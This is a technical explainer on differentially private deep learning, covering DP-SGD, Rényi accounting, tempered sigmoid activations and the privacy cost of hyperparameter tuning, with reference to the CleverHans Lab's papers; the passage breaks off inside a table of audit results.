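# CleverHans Lab research on making differentially private deep learning practical

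## What is differentially private training, and why does it cost accuracy?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 for analyzing databases, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In machine learning, the computation is training and the output is the finished model, which its owner may publish or build into a product. The CleverHans Lab, a research group in Toronto, has worked for several years on making differentially private training practical.

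Differentially private training is needed because models memorise their training data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, start from the observation that machine learning systems can reproduce excerpts of that data when probed. A membership inference attack is subtler and needs no excerpt. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, learning that a patient's file was included reveals their diagnosis. The simplest attacks guess that a record was included when the model gives high probability to the right answer, because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones. Differentially private training adds noise that narrows this gap, as *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership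 Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) illustrates, until the two kinds of example look alike.

### The guarantee

Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training procedure from dataset to finished model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

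In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) explains what ε means for a person deciding whether to contribute data. Leaving δ aside, contributing can multiply the probability of a bad outcome, such as a higher insurance premium, by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a 1% risk can rise to 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so a risk of one in 10,000 can rise to nearly 30%.

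The same factor limits membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can become at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) certain that it was. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) gives this limit as 73.1% for ε = 1, and the formula gives 99.97% for ε = 8. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends the limit to any starting odds. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the data, the attacker's certainty can reach 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 97% at ε = 8.

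For the algorithms in common use, ε = 8 gives more protection than these figures suggest. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the pair ε = 8, δ = 10^−5 significantly understates the protection that Gaussian noise gives. If the noise just meets this pair, the attacker must distinguish between two bell curves whose means are about 1.67 standard deviations apart. Starting from even odds, the best possible attacker guesses right about 80% of the time. This is still a much weaker guarantee than ε = 1.

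The parameter δ is roughly the probability that the bound fails. Mironov points out that a failure can leak somewhat more than ε allows or expose the secret completely, and that (ε, δ) does not distinguish the two. As a precaution, practitioners usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

Two rules make the definition usable for training. The composition rule covers repeated use of the same data. If one computation is ε₁-private and another is ε₂-private, publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, even if the analyst chose the second computation after seeing the first result. Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from a private output without going back to the data has the same privacy guarantee as that output.

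### Adding up the loss over many steps

Training a neural network takes thousands of steps, and each step uses the data, so composition largely determines the final ε. Adding up the ε of every step overstates the total privacy loss because it assumes the most revealing outcome each time, whereas with fresh random noise the revealing and unrevealing steps partly cancel. Tighter composition theorems exist for (ε, δ), but Mironov explains that they are hard to use with Gaussian noise, which satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Each application of a theorem produces another family of pairs to choose from, and keeping track of them soon becomes unmanageable.

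Rényi differential privacy (RDP) is Mironov's answer. It measures the distance between the two output distributions, P with a given person's data and Q without, by the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{x∼Q} [ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ].

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how much more likely a particular trained model x is when the person's data is present. A larger order α gives large ratios more weight. Near α = 1, the divergence is the average log ratio. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest log ratio, and bounding that by ε gives ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. An algorithm is (α, ε)-RDP if the divergence is at most ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whichever dataset comes first.

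The advantage is that at a fixed α the privacy losses of successive steps add. If one person can change a quantity by at most 1, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a loss of α/(2σ²) per step, or Tα/(2σ²) after T steps. To report the result in the familiar (ε, δ) form, one adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) and picks the α that minimizes the total.

For 100 steps with σ = 20 and δ = 10^−5, the total Rényi divergence bound is α/8, which converts to ε ≈ 2.5 at the best order, α ≈ 10.6. Adding up the textbook (ε, δ) bound for a single Gaussian step 100 times, with δ split evenly, gives ε ≈ 28.6. Both figures describe the same computation, with the same noise and accuracy, and differ only in the accounting. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) supplies computer-checked proofs of the conversion rules.

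### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It doesn't limit how much a single unusual example can change the parameters. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes DP-SGD, the private version that most later work uses.

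Each step begins with a random batch, which every example enters independently with some small probability q. The algorithm computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, where ordinary training needs only the average. It then replaces gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient shorter than the clipping norm C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction. Next the algorithm sums the clipped gradients, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size B. Here σ is the noise multiplier. The result takes the place of the gradient in the usual update:

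θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²I) ),

where θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to mask that change. Milad Nasr and colleagues, including Papernot, explain in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) that the parameter update only processes the noisy gradient, so it leaks nothing further. Random batches also help privacy, since most steps do not use a given person's data. In *Have it your way* (2023), Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues use 2q²α/σ² as a bound on the Rényi privacy loss of one step, which grows with the square of the sampling rate q.

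Taking this sampling into account, Abadi and colleagues showed how much careful accounting can lower ε in real training. For batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4, δ = 10^−5 and 100 passes over the data, the best earlier composition theorem gave ε = 9.34. Their "moments accountant", a close relative of RDP, gave ε = 1.26.

### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping and noise both make the gradient less accurate, and lowering the clipping threshold C reduces the noise but increases the bias from clipping. Suppose nine examples each pull a parameter by +1 and a tenth pulls it by −10, so the true sum is −1. With C = 1, the tenth example counts for only −1, the sum becomes +8, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Raising C to 10 restores the correct sum but makes the noise ten times as large, because the noise scales with C regardless of how long the gradients are. Abadi and colleagues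 suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients as a reasonable compromise.

A worked example shows how large the noise can be. Take C = 1, a noise multiplier of 1.1, a batch of 256 and a network with about 26,000 parameters, the approximate size of the one that the lab's tempered sigmoid paper uses for handwritten digits. Noise of standard deviation s in each of d coordinates has a total length of about s√d, so the noise in the averaged gradient has length

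1.1 × √26,000 / 256 ≈ 0.69.

The average of the clipped gradients has length at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if all 256 gradients have length at least 1 before clipping and point in the same direction. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the average would have a length of about 1/16, and the noise would be eleven times as long as the average.

Learning is still possible because the noise spreads over 26,000 directions. Its standard deviation along any one of them, including the direction of the true gradient, is 1.1/256, or about 0.004. Most of the noise therefore moves the parameters at right angles to the true gradient. Because the noise is independent from step to step, it adds up to a length of about 6.9 over 100 steps, while a gradient that kept its direction could contribute up to 100.

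Changing the batch or the network at the same noise multiplier gives the following:

| Batch size | Parameters | Length of noise in averaged gradient | Rényi cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26,000 | 0.69 | 1× |
| 1,024 | 26,000 | 0.17 | 16× |
| 256 | 104,000 | 1.39 | 1× |

The larger batch also samples each person four times as often per step, which raises the privacy loss per step sixteenfold by the bound from Boenisch and colleagues. One pass over the data takes a quarter as many steps, so the privacy loss per pass rises fourfold. Doubling the noise multiplier would cancel that rise and leave noise of length 0.35, half the original, but the model would still get only a quarter as many updates per pass. In their experiments, Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of training examples.

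The larger network has twice the noise under the same cap on the signal. Extra parameters usually help in ordinary deep learning, but in private training the added noise can reduce accuracy. This doesn't always happen, since Abadi and colleagues added hidden units to their digit classifier and saw no loss.

Their 2016 results give a sense of how much private training reduced accuracy at the time. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network that reached 98.3% without privacy reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2, even though part of the network had already been trained on data the researchers treated as public.

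In the standard setting, where the attacker sees the model after every step, the privacy accounting is already tight, so a better proof could not reduce these losses by allowing less noise. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, recount how earlier researchers built attacks that succeed as often as the accounting permits. To improve accuracy at the same worst-case guarantee, a trainer has to learn more from each noisy step or assume a weaker attacker.

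### The lab and the costs it took on

Nicolas Papernot leads the CleverHans Lab, which is based at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city, according to CleverHans' *Our mission*. Papernot spent a year at Google Brain after a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University and still works there part-time, according to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot*, which is why the three central papers in this line of work list different affiliations. The tempered sigmoid paper (AAAI 2021) lists Google Brain and the hyperparameter tuning paper (ICLR 2022) lists Google Research, though both appear on the lab's list of publications. The paper on private prompts (NeurIPS 2023) comes from Toronto and the Vector Institute.

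The group has also worked on the privacy guarantee itself. Boenisch and colleagues let each person set an individual ε, so the most cautious contributor no longer determines the noise level for everyone. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) proved that many examples in common benchmarks leak far less than the worst-case bound, because other examples produce nearly the same gradient. For some examples, ε is more than ten times smaller. Cebere and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that publishing only the final model gives no extra privacy against an attacker who can insert a worst-case gradient at every step.

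The three central papers address more practical obstacles, beginning with lost accuracy. In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) accept that some loss may be unavoidable when a task depends on rare examples, because the noise hides those examples in particular. They argue that this cannot explain the loss of accuracy on benchmarks as easy as MNIST, and look for the cause in the network's activation functions.

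DP-SGD is highly sensitive to the clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), so practitioners train many times and keep the best run. Every run reads the private data, but the ε they publish often covers only the final one. Papernot and Steinke work out how much private information the search itself leaks.

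The remaining obstacle is access to the model's weights, which DP-SGD needs to compute a gradient for every example. The companies behind many of the strongest language models don't release the weights and only let customers send queries and receive answers. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) therefore leave the model unchanged and apply differential privacy to the prompt.

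## Does a different activation function make private training more accurate?

A bounded activation function made private training more accurate for the small image networks that researchers trained around 2020. Papernot and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with a bounded one and gained between 1.5 and 4.6 percentage points of accuracy on three benchmarks at the same ε. Later networks were much more accurate with unbounded activations, which raises the question of why the bounded ones had helped.

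### How large activations waste the gradient

An activation function is the nonlinear step that each unit of a network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. The standard choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its output has no upper limit, so activations can keep growing as the weights grow.

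Large activations produce large gradients, because the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters through it multiplied by an error signal from the layers above. If a layer's inputs triple and the error signal stays the same, its gradient also triples. DP-SGD then clips the gradient of the whole network to length C, so growth in one layer's gradient can shrink the gradients of the others. Suppose C = 1 and a network has two layers whose gradients have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, for a total length of 1. If the first layer's gradient triples to 1.8, the total becomes 1.97 and clipping roughly halves both gradients. The second layer's gradient falls from 0.8 to about 0.41, while the noise stays as large as before.

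Papernot and colleagues tracked the length of the first layer's activations on test images while an MNIST network trained. With ReLU, the activations became about three times as large under DP-SGD as under ordinary training. With tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1, the activations under DP-SGD stayed near the level of the non-private ReLU network. A likely cause of the growth is the noise DP-SGD adds, which pushes the weights at random in every step and so tends to make them larger. The measurement shows that larger activations and lower accuracy occur together, but it doesn't show that activation size affects accuracy, because tanh also differs from ReLU in other ways.

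### The tempered sigmoid and its gradient bound

Papernot and colleagues proposed a whole family of bounded functions, the tempered sigmoids:

φ(x) = s / (1 + e^(−Tx)) − o.

The scale s sets the height of the S-curve, the inverse temperature T sets its steepness, and the offset o shifts it down, so the output always lies between −o and s − o. Setting s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1 gives tanh exactly:

2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 = (1 − e^(−2x)) / (1 + e^(−2x)) = tanh(x).

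Their mathematical argument concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier. Let z be an example's features, θ the weights and y the label, either −1 or +1. With T multiplying the classifier's score, the loss is

ℓ = ln(1 + exp(−y·T·⟨z, θ⟩)),

and differentiating with respect to θ gives a gradient of length

‖∇ℓ‖ = |T|·‖z‖ / (1 + exp(y·T·⟨z, θ⟩)) ≤ |T|·‖z‖.

The bound holds because the denominator is always greater than 1. The gradient comes close to the bound when the model gets an example badly wrong. If no feature vector is longer than 10, for instance, T = 0.1 keeps every gradient within C = 1, and clipping never changes anything. The examples' gradients then keep their relative lengths, which clipping would distort. But lowering T shrinks every gradient while the noise at a given C stays the same, so the noise becomes larger relative to the gradients.

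For k classes, Papernot and colleagues obtain the looser bound √k·|T|·‖z‖. The factor √k can be reduced to √2, because a vector of predicted probabilities is never further than √2 from the correct label's vector.

This derivation covers a linear model with fixed features. In a deep network, z is the output of the last hidden layer and changes as the network trains. With tanh, ‖z‖ cannot exceed √32, or about 5.7, in the MNIST network, because that layer has 32 units. But the gradients of earlier layers also depend on the weights between them and the output, and a bounded activation doesn't limit those weights. The derivation also puts T in the loss, while the experiments put it in the hidden units. For deep networks, the evidence is therefore experimental.

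### What the experiments found

The networks were deliberately small because the noise grows with the number of parameters. Papernot and colleagues first changed only the activation function, keeping the layers, optimizer, learning rate, clipping norm and noise multiplier the same, and averaged ten runs. Tanh gave higher accuracy than ReLU at every ε on all three datasets, reaching 98.0% on MNIST, 85.5% on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 63.84% on CIFAR-10.

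That comparison could still favour tanh if the shared settings happened to suit it. They therefore tuned each version separately, searching over the number of filters, learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of passes over the data. The best results, with δ = 10^−5 for the private runs, were these:

| Dataset | ε | Private, ReLU | Private, tanh | Not private, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
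| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Tanh closes more than half of the accuracy gap between private and non-private training on the two easier datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and just under a third of it on CIFAR-10. It brings no such gain in non-private training, where both activations reach 99.0% on MNIST and tanh is a tenth of a point behind on FashionMNIST. This is good evidence that tanh eases a problem specific to DP-SGD.

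The wider family added little beyond tanh. When Papernot and colleagues averaged the best tenth of their settings for (s, T, o), they got (1.97, 2.27, 1.15) on MNIST, (2.27, 2.61, 1.28) on FashionMNIST and (1.58, 3.00, 0.71) on CIFAR-10. The first two are close to tanh, which needs no extra tuning. In all three, T is above tanh's value of 2, although the gradient bound would suggest a lower value. All three functions also give negative outputs for negative inputs, like tanh and unlike ReLU.

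The search also showed that settings from ordinary training don't carry over to private training. For FashionMNIST with plain gradient descent, the best learning rate was 0.107 without privacy and 0.332 with it. Reusing the non-private rate would make each step about a third as long as the best one, and the privacy budget limits the number of steps, so training longer could not make up the difference. The choice of optimizer mattered much less. Private training reached 86.1% accuracy with plain gradient descent and 86.0% with Adam, a popular adaptive method. The reported ε doesn't include the privacy lost through this tuning, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, points out.

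### Is it the bound that helps?

*DPNAS* (2021) describes an automated search for network designs that work well under DP-SGD. The search chose SELU, an unbounded activation, more often than tanh. To follow this up, the researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with seven different activations:

| Activation | Negative outputs | Bounded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | no | 51.02% |
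| ReLU6 | no | yes | 53.03% |
| ELU | yes | no | 57.35% |
| HardTanh | yes | yes | 58.46% |
| Tanh | yes | yes | 59.21% |
| LeakyReLU | yes | no | 59.32% |
| SELU | yes | no | 60.16% |

The table suggests that much of tanh's advantage over ReLU came from its negative outputs. Capping ReLU at 6, which gives ReLU6, raises accuracy by two points. LeakyReLU, which has no upper limit but lets a little of the negative side through, raises it by more than eight and does as well as tanh. SELU also does well, but it is weaker evidence because its shape tends to keep activations at a standard size, a property LeakyReLU lacks. The differences among the top few are too small to rank them on one dataset, and a cap of 6 may be too loose to test the 2020 hypothesis fully.

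Whether tanh helps also depends on the rest of the network. The benchmark study *DPMLBench* (2023) compared tanh with plain DP-SGD on several architectures. On MNIST at ε = 4, a simple convolutional network lost 7.5% of its non-private accuracy with ReLU and only 3.1% with tanh. On a ResNet, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers, the loss was 5.4% with ReLU and 7.1% with tanh. Unlike the simple network, the ResNet had group normalization, which rescales the activations within each image to a standard mean and spread. When the researchers added group normalization to the simple network, accuracy generally rose, but with tanh the benefit shrank as ε grew, and above ε = 10 normalization reduced accuracy. Normalization probably already controls the size of the activations and leaves tanh little to fix, though the researchers leave the connection open.

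### Larger gains from other changes

Better input features raised accuracy more than tanh had. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, reproduced the tanh results and then beat them with a linear classifier trained on features from a ScatterNet, a cascade of untrained filters that respond to edges and textures. On FashionMNIST, the classifier reached 89.5% at ε = 2.7, about what the earlier network achieved without privacy. On CIFAR-10, ScatterNet features matched the earlier network's 66.2% accuracy while lowering ε from 7.53 to 2.6.

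The MNIST version has 39,690 weights, compared with roughly 26,000 in the tanh network, so less noise can't explain its success. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the success to faster learning. Private training behaves much like ordinary training at a low learning rate, and good features let a model make more progress in the few steps the privacy budget allows. They kept tanh in the small networks they trained on top of these features, one of which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 69.3% at ε = 3. The fixed features also limit accuracy, since the linear model reaches only 71.1% on CIFAR-10 even without privacy.

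De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, instead trained a large standard network, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet. They had to remove its batch normalization, which mixes information between examples and so is incompatible with per-example clipping. Without any normalization, the network reached 50.8% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8. Group normalization raised this to 66.3%, and increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%. Standardizing the weights added a percentage point. The next large gain, to 78.4%, came from averaging the gradients from 16 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image before clipping. The average counts as one example's gradient, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging the parameters over the course of training raised accuracy to 79.7%.

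With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies per image, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on the official test set, 15 points above the tanh network at a similar ε. Their noise multiplier was 9.4, but dividing by so large a batch left noise of only about 0.0006 per parameter in the averaged gradient. A batch of 256 with a noise multiplier of 1.1 leaves seven times as much. Wide-ResNets normally use ReLU, and De and colleagues describe their changes to the architecture in detail without mentioning a different activation. High private accuracy therefore doesn't require bounded activations. They did not test whether tanh would help or hurt in this network.

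Papernot and colleagues' broader claim, that designers should choose the architecture for private training from the start, has held up much better than their advice to use tanh. De and colleagues present their result as a case for standard architectures, but their network gained 29 points from changes to its normalization and training, and averaging over copies before clipping makes sense only in DP-SGD. *How to DP-fy ML* finds no consensus on whether to change the architecture at all. The preference for small networks has held up only in part. At ε = 1, a 16-layer Wide-ResNet slightly beat the 40-layer one, and the ScatterNet model beat both, reaching 60.3% against 56.8% for the 16-layer network.

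Recent work has improved little on the 81.4% under the same conditions. De and colleagues note that another group soon used their techniques, together with a further form of normalization, to reach 82.5%. In *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), a new optimizer slightly outperformed DP-SGD at every ε above 1, again on a Wide-ResNet with batches of about 4,096. The new method in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reached at most 72.82% on CIFAR-10 when training from scratch.

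In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report far higher accuracy, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, but for a weaker guarantee that protects the images and treats their labels as public. They add randomness to the network's output probabilities. Backpropagation then uses the private image again to compute the weight updates, so the post-processing property alone does not extend the guarantee from the noisy outputs to the finished model.

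CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to the data that needs protection. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tried the same techniques on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Normalization generally helped, but larger batches and multiple copies per image did not on the retinal photographs. At ε = 8 on those photographs, a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch scored 57.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and a small network on ScatterNet features scored 67.4. Mokhtari and colleagues still used tanh or tempered sigmoids, but only in the two-layer classifiers they trained on top of large pretrained models.

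### What drives accuracy in private language models

For language models, the main question has been how to divide computation between model size, batch size and number of steps. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT text models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels. They predict the final loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. For a given amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, and the saved computation goes largely into bigger batches. Well-chosen configurations used 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline ones at comparable accuracy and privacy. The study did not measure the effect of the activation function,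 which was the same throughout.

Google used a refined version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Its architecture, described in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), contradicts the 2020 advice. Its activation, GeGLU, multiplies two functions of the input together, so its output can grow even faster than ReLU's. A normalization step rescales the input of every attention and feedforward layer. The main compromise for privacy was cutting training sequences to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) to allow batches of about 518,000 sequences. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the total length of the noise in the averaged gradient is only about 0.04 times the clipping norm despite the billion parameters, compared with 0.69 times for the small digit classifier.

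The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence, which is weaker than a guarantee for each person or document, because a long document can fill several sequences and the training mixture repeats some documents. When Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with 50-token passages from its training data, they detected no memorised continuations, whereas all the non-private Gemma models showed some. VaultGemma answers only 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a non-private Gemma model of the same size answers 40%. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. More computation alone may not close that gap, since McKenna and colleagues found that it sometimes barely lowers the loss unless the dataset or the privacy budget grows too.

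## How much privacy does hyperparameter tuning cost?

Searching for good hyperparameters can double or triple ε, according to the most widely applicable proofs. Attacks on tuned models have so far found much less leakage than those proofs allow.

### How a hyperparameter can leak

A hyperparameter is usually a single number or choice, so it can reveal far less than a model's weights. Papernot and Steinke built an example in which it still leaks private information. They drew 40 points from two clusters in the plane and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. Its only hyperparameter was a weight that set how heavily training penalised points on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. On the original data, raising this weight lowered accuracy. They then added eight outliers to one class, all at one spot much nearer the centre of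 the other class, and the best weight became about 8. Anyone who sees the chosen weight can therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data.

The example is artificial, and it changes eight records, while differential privacy concerns a change to one person's data. But the search used no noise, so nothing limits how far a single record could move the result in some other dataset. The same is true of the common practice of tuning without privacy and then training once with DP-SGD at the chosen settings.

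### Why the best of ten runs can cost 10ε

An obvious remedy is to make every run in the search private. If each of k runs is ε-private, the total privacy loss is at most kε by composition. For a fixed k, the worst-case loss is not much smaller when only the best model is released and the other k − 1 stay secret.

A base algorithm with ε = 1 might have two possible outcomes, good and bad, and return the bad one with probability 0.731 on one dataset and 0.269 on its neighbour, a ratio of e. The best of ten runs is bad only if all ten are bad, which has probability 0.731^10 ≈ 0.044 on the first dataset and 0.269^10 ≈ 0.000002 on the second. The ratio is now e^10, or about 22,000, so the privacy loss of the search is the full 10ε.

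This example concerns guarantees with δ = 0. With a small positive δ, composition theorems give a bound on privacy loss that grows roughly with √k, and Papernot and Steinke note that extending the example to that case isn't straightforward.

### A random number of runs

The solution is to make the number of runs random. Before the search starts, the algorithm draws a number K from a chosen distribution. For each of the K runs, it picks a candidate setting at random, trains a model privately and scores it. It returns the best model with its settings and keeps everything else secret, including K. If K became public, an observer would be in the same position as if the number of runs were fixed.

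In the two-outcome example, suppose K follows a geometric distribution with a mean of ten. The search then returns the bad outcome with probability 0.214 on the first dataset and 0.035 on the second, a ratio of only 6. A bad result no longer requires ten failed runs, because the search may have stopped after one. On the second dataset, single-run searches account for about three quarters of the bad results.

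Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if each run is ε-private and the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution, the whole search is 3ε-private, however long it is on average. Papernot and Steinke extended this to the truncated negative binomial family of distributions, which has a shape parameter η above −1 and a parameter γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ means a longer search. The search is (2 + η)ε-private. Setting η = 1 gives the geometric distribution and Liu and Talwar's 3ε, and η = 0 gives the logarithmic distribution and 2ε.

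The proof uses the generating function of K, f(x) = E[x^K]. Let Q₁(y) be the probability that one run on the first dataset returns model y, and q₁ the probability that a run scores no better than y. The search returns y if one run produces it and no other run beats it, which has probability of about Q₁(y)·f′(q₁), where f′ is the derivative of f. With Q₂ and q₂ for the neighbouring dataset, the ratio between the two is

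[Q₁(y) / Q₂(y)] · [f′(q₁) / f′(q₂)].

The privacy of a single run limits the first factor to e^ε. The second factor depends on how steeply f′ rises. For a fixed k, f′(x) = k·x^(k−1), so the second factor can reach e^((k−1)ε), which makes kε in total. For the negative binomial family, f′(x) is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1 − γ)(1 − x))^(1+η).

Here 1 − x is the probability that a run beats y. Because a single run is private, this probability differs between the datasets by a factor of at most e^ε, so the second factor is at most e^((1+η)ε). Adding the exponents gives (2 + η)ε.

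According to the formula, pushing η below zero would reduce the privacy loss further, but the search then becomes too unreliable. Suppose only one run in a hundred gives a good model. At η = −0.5, the search finds one with probability at most 10%, no matter how many runs it does on average, because most searches stop after a few runs and a small number go on for very long. Liu and Talwar also proved that any general method that is even weakly useful must have a privacy loss of roughly 2ε.

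### The cost for DP-SGD

DP-SGD needs a positive δ, so Papernot and Steinke prove their main result for Rényi differential privacy. Suppose one run has Rényi loss ε at order α and ε̂ at a second order α̂. The search then has a loss at order α of at most

ε_search = ε + (1 + η)(1 − 1/α̂)·ε̂ + (1 + η)·log(1/γ)/α̂ + log E[K]/(α − 1).

The first term is the privacy loss from releasing one trained model. The second and third terms account for the comparison with the other runs, whose chance of being selected also depends on the data. The order α̂ can be any number that is at least 1, and a larger α̂ raises the second term but lowers the third. The last term grows only with the logarithm of the average number of runs.

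The earlier example of 100 noisy steps, with total Rényi loss α/8 and ε ≈ 2.5 at δ = 10^−5, shows how large these terms are. For a logarithmic search averaging ten runs, the best orders are α ≈ 11.5 and α̂ ≈ 5.4. The four terms are then 1.44, 0.55, 0.67 and 0.22, and the conversion to (ε, δ) adds 1.10. The total ε is about 4.0, compared with 8.8 for composing ten runs. If the search averages 100 runs, the total rises only to 4.6, compared with 36.5 for composition.

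A low ε is little use if the search often stops before it finds good settings. The Poisson distribution avoids this problem because its values cluster around the mean μ. Its bound is ε + μ·δ̂ + log μ/(α − 1), provided that one run is also (ε̂, δ̂)-private with e^ε̂ ≤ 1 + 1/(α − 1). Applied to the same example, the formulas give the following for an average of ten runs:

| Number of runs | ε of the search | Chance of at most one run | Share of single runs the winner beats, on average |
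|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 8.8 | 0% | 91% |
| Poisson | 4.4 | 0.05% | 90% |
| Geometric | 4.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Logarithmic | 4.0 | 27% | 75% |

Here the Poisson search is almost as reliable as ten fixed runs with half the ε, and it is more reliable than the geometric search with a smaller ε. But K can be zero, in which case the algorithm returns an arbitrary output, and when δ = 0, no fixed multiple of ε bounds the privacy loss. In the two-outcome example, a Poisson search averaging ten runs gives a ratio of about 100, and the ratio keeps growing as the mean increases.

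Papernot and Steinke tested the distributions by tuning the learning rate of a convolutional network on MNIST. They searched between 0.025 and 1 and fixed the other settings at 60 passes over the data, batches of 256, a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.1. Averaged over 500 repetitions of the search, the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total ε. This was an easy search over one hyperparameter, and their calculations suggest that a negative binomial with η = 0.5 does better when the budget is larger and the owner wants to come very close to the best setting. They found the differences between distributions fairly small overall.

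Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that doubling or tripling ε could be prohibitive. The proof assumes that the search picks its candidates at random, so it doesn't cover adaptive searches, which use earlier results to choose the next setting. For a moderate number of adaptive runs, Mohapatra and colleagues (2022) found that plain Rényi composition often gives a lower ε than Liu and Talwar's method.

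All candidates must also meet the same privacy bound, which is awkward when the search includes the batch size or the number of steps. In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) give each combination just enough noise to meet a common (ε, δ) target. They then use the largest privacy loss among the candidates at each Rényi order.

### Do attacks find this leakage?

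The general bound can barely be improved in the worst case. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) constructed a base algorithm with ε = 1 and three possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best. For two neighbouring datasets, the middle outcome is e times as likely on the first as on the second, and the best outcome is e times less likely. Both differences make the search more likely to return the middle outcome on the first dataset. When the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, the search has an ε of 2.96, just under the bound of 3.

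DP-SGD may behave much better than this contrived algorithm, so Xiang and colleagues audited it. In an audit, researchers attack the algorithm many times and work out the smallest ε consistent with their success rate. They trained ResNets on 5,000 images, tuned the clipping norm, learning rate and number of steps, and drew K from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21. The attacker saw every step of the winning run and tried to tell whether the data included one extra record. Each audit simulated 2,000 searches.

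The table shows the results for an especially revealing extra record, whose gradient always has the maximum length C and points along a single coordinate. For settings tested on several image datasets, the table gives the range of results from the more successful of two attacks.

| ε of one run | General bound for the search | Audit, normal scoring | Audit, attacker sets the score | Audit, attacker sets the score and there are no other records |
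|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.19 |
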